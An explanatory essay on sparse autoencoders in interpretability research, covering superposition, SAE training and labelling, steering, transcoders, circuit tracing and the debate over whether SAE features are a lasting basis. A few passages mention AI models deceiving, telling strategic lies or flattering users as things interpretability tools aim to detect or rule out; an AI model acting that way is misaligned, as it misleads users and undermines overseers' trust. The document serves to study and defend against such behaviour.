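# Are sparse autoencoder features a lasting basis for interpreting neural networks?

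## What a sparse autoencoder does and what is in dispute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It turns each snapshot of that activity into a short list of active entries from a large dictionary, which it learns during training without researchers specifying the entries in advance. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network by identifying its parts and what each one does. SAEs became one of the field's main tools in 2023 and 2024 because many of their dictionary entries seemed to match things a person could name, such as text in Arabic script or DNA sequences. Researchers still disagree about whether those entries are the parts of the network or only a convenient way of describing it.

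### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long, called the activation. Image models hold similar lists for patches of a picture. A neuron is one position in such a list, at least in layers that apply a simple nonlinear function to each position separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

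Explaining a network would be much easier if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing. Some do, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

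Such cases are common. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older GPT-2. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses a looser threshold and counts 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total, whose explanations captured more than half of the variance in their behaviour. The low scores may be partly due to GPT-4, which wrote worse explanations than people did.

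A concept might correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions across many neurons, rather than to a single neuron. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen". On this view, the activation is the sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of concept i and aᵢ is the strength at which it is present. A neuron that tracks one concept is the special case where the concept's direction lies along a single coordinate.

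A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the length of the list. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to store more features (properties that the model itself represents) than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, because when two directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like a faint trace of the other.

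In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to see whether such an arrangement would ever emerge. The input x is a list of made-up features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then tries to recover it, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on more important features. With two dimensions and five features that are nearly always present, the network keeps the two most important features at right angles and drops the rest. When the features are rare, it stores extra ones in directions that are not all at right angles. If the five features are rare and equally important, it arranges them in a regular pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the network does best by keeping only as many features as it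 has dimensions.

The ReLU matters because of what it does to small errors. Put three features into two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two directions is cos 120° = −½, so when one feature is present alone, the other two read out as negative numbers, and ReLU sets them to zero. The interference costs nothing. Trouble comes only when features coincide, and rarity takes care of most of that. If each of the three turns up independently on 1% of inputs, two or more turn up together on about 0.03%. (The pentagon is slightly worse off, since neighbouring directions overlap positively. The trained networks use a small negative b to cut off that noise.)

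So superposition can happen, and there is a clear reason for it. Elhage and colleagues claimed little more than this, and thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons can be observed directly, while superposition is one explanation of them, but the two are easily confused. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. A single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each have a different correct next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts, even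 though no directions overlap.

### From an activation to a list of latents

If superposition holds in a real model, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. Recovering both the directions and how they combine in each activation is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning, and SAEs are a simple method for tackling it. According to *Position* (2025), early SAEs worked directly on images such as handwritten digits and picked out edges.

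For a language model, a researcher runs a large body of text through it, saves the activations from one layer, and leaves the model itself untouched. The SAE takes each activation x and first encodes it:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix with one row per dictionary entry, and b and c are learned offsets. Each number in z is the value of one latent. There are usually many more latents than numbers in x, and on any given token nearly all of them should be zero. Many papers call latents "features", which somewhat presumes that they match features of the model. Since that is in dispute, it is useful to keep the terms separate and use "latent" for what the SAE has learned, whether or not it matches a feature of the model.

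Then comes the decoder:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is a direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their values. Whatever x̂ misses is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the latents and is weighted by λ. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without such a penalty, the SAE could memorise its input and disentangle nothing. Training could also lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, fix the length of every direction to prevent this.

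In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, suppose the features are Arabic script, DNA strings and legal citations, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that an SAE has learned exactly these directions for both its encoder and its decoder, with offsets of zero. A token of Arabic script at strength 0.9 gives the activation (0.9, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of this activation with each direction and gets 0.9, −0.45 and −0.45. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, which leaves the latents (0.9, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 0.9 × (1, 0), which matches the original activation exactly. By contrast, the first raw coordinate of the activation is 0.9 for Arabic script and −0.45 for both DNA and legal citations at the same strength, so it responds to all three features but doesn't distinguish the last two.

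The example also shows how much recovering features depends on sparsity. With Arabic script and DNA both present at 0.9, the activation is (0.45, 0.78) and the encoder's scores are 0.45, 0.45 and −0.9. The right latents switch on, but at half their proper strength. With all three features present equally, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder could recover anything. Overlaps are much smaller in a space of thousands of dimensions, but recovery depends on sparsity in the same way.

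The L1 penalty pulls every active latent towards zero, even when one feature appears alone. With λ = 0.2, the loss for our Arabic token is (0.9 − v)² + 0.2v, where v is the latent's value, and the minimum is at v = 0.8 instead of 0.9. This shrinkage is one reason why many later SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs only the squared error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that top-k SAEs rebuild activations better than ReLU ones at the same sparsity. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, adopts the rule to avoid the shrinkage.

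Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder over better algorithms partly because they wanted a method that scales. They trained on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find structure that is present in the activations but that the model itself cannot extract. Recovering sparse sums exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case, and the language model surely isn't doing it. A one-layer encoder has roughly the power of the model's own layers, so using one is a sensible precaution, though it does not guarantee that the model extracts the same structure as the SAE.

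### Labels, scores and interventions

Training produces directions and numbers but doesn't label the latents in words. Researchers usually name a latent by collecting the passages on which it takes its highest values and looking for what they have in common. No team can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers use automated interpretation, in which one language model writes the label and then a model uses it to predict when the latent is active.

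Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline for labeling latents. They record the activations of a dictionary's latents over 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they show a language model 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and ask for a description, such as "American football positions, specifically the tight end". They then test the description with a scorer model. In detection, the scorer sees only the description and must pick out which of several new sentences activate the latent. Fuzzing is a finer test in which the scorer must judge whether the correct tokens are highlighted in each sentence. In simulation, an older method, the scorer predicts the latent's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Writing labels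 this way costs about $200 per million latents.

Latents vary a good deal in how well they can be described. Cunningham and colleagues print the first five latents of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. The description "instances of the letter 'W'" and words beginning with it scored 0.55 by simulation, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than an uninformative description would score. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists one from Llama 3.3 70B under the machine-written label "clean and prepared processing", which may be too vague to rule anything out.

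A high score can also mislead. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well for it because the test put too little weight on false alarms. Labels based on the passages that activate a latent most strongly are specific, but they often fail for weaker activations, which may make up most of its activity. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling evenly across the range of activations can instead produce labels too broad to mean anything. They also found latents that are hard to explain by the inputs that activate them but have an obvious effect on output, including one that makes the model produce words related to reputation.

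Researchers also score dictionaries as a whole, usually by the average number of active latents per input (L0) and the share of variance explained, which compares the squared reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. Training rewards low L0 and high variance explained, so these scores are not independent evidence of a dictionary's quality. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case in which an infinitely large dictionary could hold an entry for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent, yet have no structure.

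A harder test is to replace x with x̂ in the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. The result depends heavily on the measure used. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, which compares it with setting the activation to zero. Yet the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

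Researchers intervene to test whether a latent affects the model's behaviour, which the evidence above does not show. Steering means adding or removing a direction in the activations to change that behaviour. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Holding it at its highest observed value after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10 shifted the output towards Arabic script. In 2024 Anthropic did the same with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model Claude 3 Sonnet mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant, as Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts. These results are of some value because the SAE is trained without the model's output,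 so its latents could have captured patterns in the text that the model does not use, and at least these two did not.

Steering does not need an SAE, however. It can use any direction in the model's activations, and a linear probe is a simpler way to find one. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect one labelled property from activations. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, illustrates the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons. Researchers have the model process cats in many contexts, average the activations to get, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35), and treat the result as the cat direction. This requires someone to think of cats first and gather the examples. An SAE needs no labels during training, so it can find properties that nobody was looking for. But when researchers already know what to look for, a probe is the natural alternative, and they need a reason to do the extra work of using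 an SAE.

### What it would mean for the features to last

The central question, which Bricken and colleagues raised, is whether models are made of features in some fundamental sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They called themselves agnostic, but took some encouragement from finding similar latents in two separately trained models.

The question of whether SAE features are durable can mean at least three things. The most ambitious claim is that latents are the model's own variables, the quantities it actually computes with. If that were true, there would be a correct dictionary, or something close to one. Careful teams should converge on it, and later methods would refine it but not overturn it.

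A much more modest hope is that the SAE remains a useful instrument. Like a microscope with known distortions, it would be worth using if it revealed things that researchers could check by other means. Its latents would not need to be natural units, as long as they led to such findings efficiently compared with other methods.

Other methods may replace the sparse autoencoder (SAE) but keep its central idea, which is to describe a network in terms of simple parts, only a few of which are needed for any input. A transcoder keeps the sparse dictionary but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it models the layer's computation and not only its activations. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights instead of its activations. If methods like these succeed, the SAE will have been an early version of a lasting approach.

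Success in one of these senses does not imply success in the others. A latent that matches no variable in the model might still help a researcher find a real flaw, and a real unit could be of no practical use if a probe finds the same thing quickly.

Researchers hold four views on SAEs. Some think dictionary features are the right units for explaining a network, even if present SAEs find them imperfectly. Others value SAEs only as a tool for discovery. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* takes this view. A third group expects a different approach to replace SAEs, based on weights, ordinary neurons, curved shapes in activation space or plain-language readouts. A fourth would rather keep the research problem fixed, using objectively scored tasks as proxies for the real goal, and let the methods change.

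Experiments can test much of what is in dispute. There is reason to doubt that latents match the model's own variables if the sparsity objective makes them differ from the model's features, if two dictionaries for the same layer contain different latents, or if latents reflect the text more than the model. Comparisons with probes and other simple methods mainly test how useful SAEs are as tools.

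### A short timeline

- September 2022: Elhage and colleagues publish the toy-model argument for superposition.
- May 2023: OpenAI publishes its automated explanations of GPT-2's neurons, most of them poor.
- September and October 2023: Cunningham and colleagues, then Bricken and colleagues, report that SAE latents in small language models are easier to interpret than neurons.
- May and June 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI scale the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, with dictionaries of millions of latents.
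- March 2025: Google DeepMind's interpretability team makes SAEs a lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. Astral Codex Ten, looking back from 2026, describes the mood of 2024 and 2025 as confused and miserable.
- June 2026: The argument over steering is still running. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) records a new paper whose title claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", in answer to an earlier one whose title claimed the reverse.
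- October 2026: Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons are legible as they stand. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls this "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

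## The view that dictionary features are the right units

Researchers who hold this view start from the fact that an activation space with thousands of dimensions is too large for anyone to explore point by point. Bricken and colleagues see no way to understand such a space unless it splits into parts that people can study separately. Their argument that dictionary entries are those parts depends on two assumptions. If directions in the activations stand for concepts, there is probably a basic set of directions that combine to make the others. If only a few members of that set are present at any moment, a method that searches for sparse sums should find them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, likewise present dictionary learning as the natural approach if one already believes that concepts are directions and that networks store them in superposition.

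There is a reason to use sparsity here, since the same rarity that lets a network overlap its directions with little interference should also let a dictionary separate them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that theory and earlier experiments both support this, because training with an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated a dataset. But those results apply to data that are sparse sums, and the method was partly meant to find out whether a language model's activations are too.

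Defenders of this view also have an answer to apparent counterexamples. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first looked inside it for features of the form "black has a piece here", and the model did not seem to store the board as directions. Neel Nanda then found that it did, once he looked for "the player to move has a piece here". Templeton and colleagues remark that dictionary learning would have avoided the original assumption, because researchers don't have to choose the features in advance. That is true, but it doesn't show that the method finds most of the right features. They also cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi titled *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*.

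If the view is correct, a lot of other work becomes easier. Bricken and colleagues expect a good decomposition to let researchers work out what each feature contributes to a given output, monitor the network for a particular feature, change behaviour predictably, and design inputs that activate a feature. Cunningham and colleagues mention a much larger hope, "enumerative safety", in which researchers explain a model through a complete list of its features and can then guarantee, for instance, that it will not deceive anyone. Researchers can audit a model for flaws even if the list has gaps, but to give this kind of guarantee they need a complete list, and the features on it must be what the model actually computes with.

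Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to avoid the problem by training models to have very sparse activations, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, for the reason the four-context example illustrates. So they stopped changing how the models were trained and looked for the features after training instead.

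### The founding experiments

Cunningham and colleagues used simulation to score how interpretable 150 latents were in two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. For comparison, they also scored directions chosen in other ways, including single coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are as far from a bell curve as possible. In the early layers, the latents were far easier to interpret than the other directions. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The scoring method may partly explain this, since it ignores a latent's effect on the output, which is often the best guide to interpreting latents in late layers.

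One underappreciated side result is that dictionaries with fewer entries than the activation has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones. A dictionary that small cannot separate out more features than there are dimensions, so interpretable latents alone are not evidence of superposition.

Their other main test asked whether a few latents could account for a specific behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the values of the latents. They then ran the original sentence and edited its activations at each token:

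x′ = x + Σ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ) dⱼ

Here zⱼ is the latent's value on the original sentence, z̄ⱼ its value on the altered one, and dⱼ its direction. The sum covers only the latents the researchers chose to edit. If those latents carry the relevant information, editing them should move the model's predictions towards those for the "Vanessa" sentence. Getting equally close to those predictions took fewer and smaller edits with latents than with PCA components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which is good evidence that sparsity was responsible. PCA is a fairly weak baseline, though. Its components have to be at right angles to each other, so anyone who accepts superposition should expect them to do badly.

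The paper's dictionaries did not capture everything the model uses. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised perplexity from 25 to 40. This is a serious loss, since perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing. The researchers also varied the sparsity penalty and plotted the number of active latents against the unexplained variance. If each activation were the sum of, say, 40 true features, one might expect the error to fall quickly up to about 40 latents and then level off. Instead, the curve was smooth, with no such bend. In what was one of the first papers on the method, Cunningham and colleagues already took this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition, though they said that confirming it would require many more experiments.

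Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, where they could check individual latents much more closely. For the Arabic-script latent, they tested whether it is active only on Arabic script, whether it is active on all of it, whether it has the right effect on the output, and whether any neuron already does the same job. Arabic script makes up 25% of the tokens on which the latent is barely active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent is inactive on some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-", where a different latent is active. No neuron comes close to matching it. The most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and at least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the latent's direction.

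They also trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point, and trained a separate dictionary on it. The closest match to the Arabic latent in this second dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with the original across about 41 million tokens. The closest matches for Hebrew and for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had correlations of 0.92 and 0.85. These latents were hand-picked, so the figures are weak evidence of how well whole dictionaries agree.

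To assess typical latents, one of the researchers scored 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. He sampled from the full range of activation strengths because many polysemantic neurons look clean if one sees only their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable and 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. A language model given only a description of a latent was also right 74% of the time when picking out the tokens that the latent promotes, against 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. The researchers left out about 11% of the dictionary's 4,096 latents from these tests because they were never or almost never active, but the gap between latents and neurons is still very large.

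Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. A much larger dictionary, with 131,072 latents, preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues recommended caution with these numbers because the remaining few percent may involve a great many rare features.

Larger dictionaries contain narrower latents. The dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. This is called feature splitting, and it seems to be a problem for the view that there is a fixed list of units. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised list which an unlimited dictionary would return, and that similar features cluster together within it. A small dictionary would summarise this list, with one entry for each cluster. If so, the choice of dictionary size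 matters less than it seems. But the conjecture concerns a dictionary that nobody can train, and their own latents did not split like the branches of a tree, as some also merged when the dictionaries grew.

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on a layer halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were.

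The best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other monuments and similar bridges. The dictionary was trained only on text, yet the latent is also active on images of the bridge. It was the most active latent on average for the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language the researchers showed. When they held it at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the direction has a specific effect, but it is weak evidence about how the model ordinarily uses the latent, because ten times the maximum is far outside anything the model normally encounters.

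Two latents that respond to code are stronger evidence for this view, because they are hard to dismiss as lists of similar-looking words. One responds to errors. It is active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose, and it also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Raising it on correct code made the model produce an error message, and setting it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model give the output that the code would have had without the bug. The other latent tracks functions that perform addition, including functions that only call another function that adds. Holding it high made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

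Most of the latents were also not just copies of individual neurons, since for 82% of those the researchers checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3.

Templeton and colleagues claimed much less than the reception of their paper might suggest. They had no independent measure of success, only reconstruction and sparsity, which are proxies for interpretability. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet did. They called features and superposition "a pragmatically useful theory" that "still isn't that tested", and thought it plausible that some features are curved, higher-dimensional shapes rather than single directions.

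### From describing states to tracing computation

An SAE describes the activation at one point in a network, but an explanation of behaviour also has to cover how the network gets from one point to the next. Cunningham and colleagues had made a start on this by tracing the causes of a last-layer latent that predicts a closing bracket. They removed latents from the layer before it one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal weakened the bracket latent. Repeating this for earlier layers produced a small tree of causes. However, the method requires running the model again for every candidate latent, and it shows that one latent affects another but not how.

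Each layer of the network reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its own results to it. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each token by passing it through a set of neurons. The connection between a latent that describes the state before an MLP and one that describes the state after it has no fixed strength. The first latent's influence on the second passes through all those neurons, and each neuron may be on or off depending on what else is present.

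A transcoder replaces the MLP with something easier to follow. If x is what the MLP reads and y is what it writes, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(Ex + c) and ŷ = Dz + b

and training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The formula is almost the same as for an SAE, except that the target is the MLP's output and not its input. When latent j in an early transcoder has value zⱼ, it adds zⱼdⱼ to the residual stream. Latent i in a later transcoder reads the stream through its encoder row eᵢ. Ignoring attention and the rescaling between layers, the direct contribution of j to i is

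zⱼ (eᵢ · dⱼ)

The part in brackets depends only on the trained weights, so it's the same for every input. If it is 0.5 and zⱼ is 2, latent j contributes 1.0. If everything else, including the offset, contributes −0.7, latent i has a value of 0.3, and without latent j it would be zero. A researcher can list every contribution, and they add up exactly to the total. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda used transcoders in this way in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

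Templeton and colleagues also wanted to use transcoders. But which layer computes a feature makes little difference in training, so a network may spread the computation over several layers. They called this cross-layer superposition and considered it a fundamental problem. Separate transcoders for each MLP would learn several partial copies of such a feature. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones, with a different direction for each. A feature that the network builds up over ten layers can then appear as a single latent.

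Ten months later, Anthropic published two papers based on this idea. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method and tests it on an 18-layer language model. The researchers build a "replacement model", in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs, and then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method, the graph records the direct effect of every active latent, input token and "error node" on every other latent and on the possible outputs. An error node holds whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at some point in the network. Including these nodes keeps the totals correct, but they have no label or explanation, so if much of an answer depends on them, the graph mostly shows where the researchers lack an explanation.

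The cross-layer transcoder replaces only the MLPs, so it does not break down the work of attention. The graph can follow information from one token to another without explaining why attention moved it. A graph also describes the replacement model, which could reach the right answer by a different route from the original. Researchers therefore use it to form hypotheses, which they test by changing latents and watching the output. In one such test, replacing latents for Texas with latents for California changed the model's answer to Sacramento. The blogger ht0324, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found this result convincing. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) is suitably careful in saying that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

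### A rhyme planned in advance

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. Its most discussed example is a rhyming couplet. Language models produce one token at a time, so one might expect, as ht0324 did, that they write most of a line before looking for a rhyming word.

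The prompt began "He saw a carrot", and the model had to supply the next line. In the graph, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, after the model had read the first line but before it had written any of the second. Neither word had just appeared, so these latents represented possible endings, whereas the Arabic-script latent responds to the current token. In ht0324's account, the "rabbit" and "habit" latents then guided the wording of the whole line so that it led up to its rhyme.

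Supporters of dictionary features hoped for this sort of finding. Nobody had to build a detector for the final word of a line the model had not yet written, and the graph connects the latents for that word to the words in between. An SAE at a single layer might have contained a latent for "rabbit", but it could not have shown how that latent influenced the rest of the line.

In the example, information about the end of the line was present and in use before the line began, and "planning" need not mean anything more deliberate than that. ht0324, a reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the two papers, wrote that Claude "decides" on the last word and then works out a sentence that gets there. That slightly overstates the finding, because two candidates were active at the newline. The observation holds even if "carrot" also had an influence, as ht0324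 suspected, which is reasonable given how strongly carrots suggest rabbits.

In another case from the same paper, which Willison highlights in his blog note *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the same prompt in three languages produced similar circuits. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have also worked together on replications and extensions of the method, which are hosted on Neuronpedia. But we still can't tell from a couplet and a few well-chosen prompts how often the method gives a clear answer.

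### Has the SAE already been replaced?

A sceptic could say that this history settles the question against SAEs, because the researchers who study the network most closely would not have needed different units so soon if SAE latents were its real ones. The group that did most to promote SAEs moved its main work to transcoders within a year of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Gonçalo Paulo, who led the work on automated interpretation, reached a similar verdict with Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose in the 2025 paper *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*.

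The usual reply is that only the training target changed. A transcoder latent is still an entry in a large learned dictionary and is still inactive on most tokens. Researchers still label it from examples and test it by changing its value. Willison describes circuit tracing as an extension of the previous year's features, and the documentation of *circuit-tracer* calls transcoder latents "features" without comment. The change also followed from a problem that Templeton and colleagues had identified themselves, so it looks more like progress within a research programme than abandonment of it.

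I think this reply is right about the kind of unit and less convincing about the particular units.

Suppose an MLP reads "Texas" and "capital" and writes "Austin". An SAE on its input might have one latent for Texas and another for capitals. A transcoder might have a single latent that is active only when both are present, because that combination triggers the output. Both dictionaries would be correct, since the SAE describes what the input contains and the transcoder describes what the MLP does with it. But because their entries differ, anyone who says that dictionary features are *the* units of the network has to specify which dictionary they mean.

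An SAE and a transcoder might learn different latents because they are trained on different targets. But even two SAEs trained on the same layer and data, with the same settings, can learn different latents when only the random initialization changes.

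## The view that sparse autoencoders are a tool for discovery

Two SAE training runs can give different latents, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a definitive list of a network's parts. It matters much less to researchers who use SAEs as a source of ideas. A latent that leads them to a flaw in a model is useful even if a second SAE would not have led them to it, as long as they can confirm the flaw some other way.

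### Known and unknown concepts

Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and three colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Position*. By 2025, large comparisons had found SAEs worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts in text and at steering models towards them. Yet other researchers kept making discoveries with SAE-like dictionaries, such as the rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned in advance. Peng and colleagues explain this by noting that the disappointing tasks all begin with a concept that somebody has already chosen, as in "does this text mention dogs?" When researchers ask what makes people click on a headline, they don't yet know the concept and are trying to find it.

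"Unknown" has a narrow sense here. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that headlines about surprise get more clicks.

It is easy to explain why SAEs do worse than probes and prompting when the concept is known. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually omit some that it has. Someone with labelled texts about dogs might as well train a probe on the activation itself. Anyone who wants a model to talk about dogs can just ask it to, since developers train models to follow instructions. But neither method helps a person who cannot yet name the concept. An SAE supplies thousands of candidates, which a computer can search for those related to whatever the researcher wants to explain. The candidates also have to be fairly precise. If the "rabbit" latent had been active for every animal,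 nobody could have used it to tell whether the model was representing a particular rhyme.

SAEs can also be useful for discovery when their latents are unreliable. Suppose a latent for surprise is active on only two thirds of the headlines that mention surprise. It would be a poor detector, but it could still suggest the hypothesis that surprise predicts clicks. The researcher can then test that hypothesis without using the latent, by labeling all the headlines for surprise directly and checking whether the labels predict clicks.

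Peng and colleagues accept that someone could think the most important problems involve known concepts. For example, a developer who wants to stop a model from flattering its users already knows what to look for. They also mention some recent successes for SAEs on such tasks, so they claim only that SAEs have a comparative advantage in discovery.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga defends SAEs even though they did not help in agarriga's own research, which was on small recurrent networks that people can still analyse by hand. The essay says that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance in activations and that many latents are uninterpretable, and it praises probes for jobs such as detecting strategic lies. But it calls the turn against SAEs an overcorrection, because a good portion of the latents do make sense. It is more ambitious than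 Peng and colleagues in one respect, since it regards finding a model's concepts as the only way to fully understand how the model thinks. It has much higher hopes for later SAEs than for present ones, and proposes ways to build better ones, such as using reinforcement learning to choose which latents are active.

### Hypotheses about text

Before *Position*, the same five researchers built a discovery method, which they describe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with texts paired with outcomes, such as headlines and their click rates. An existing model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises the whole text, and the researchers train an SAE with roughly a thousand latents on these embeddings. A regression with an L1 penalty then selects the 20 latents that best predict the outcome. GPT-4o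 describes each selected latent by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly. A cheaper language model then marks which new texts fit each description, and a second regression tests whether these marks predict the outcome.

The final test is of the description, which may not match the latent very well. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 when the description fits, and let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1. The predictive strength of the latent is

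S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

and S(Ẑ) is the same quantity for the description. Then

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]}

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description. Suppose both are 0.95 and the latent and description each apply to 10% of texts. Then δ is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, so if the latent has a strength of 0.2, the description must have a strength of at least 0.14. If precision and recall fall to 0.8, δ rises to 0.22, which is more than the latent's strength, and the guarantee disappears. Most of the effects the researchers found for headlines were between 0.09 and 0.16, so the theorem is mainly a reason to try the method, and the evidence has to come from the test on new texts.

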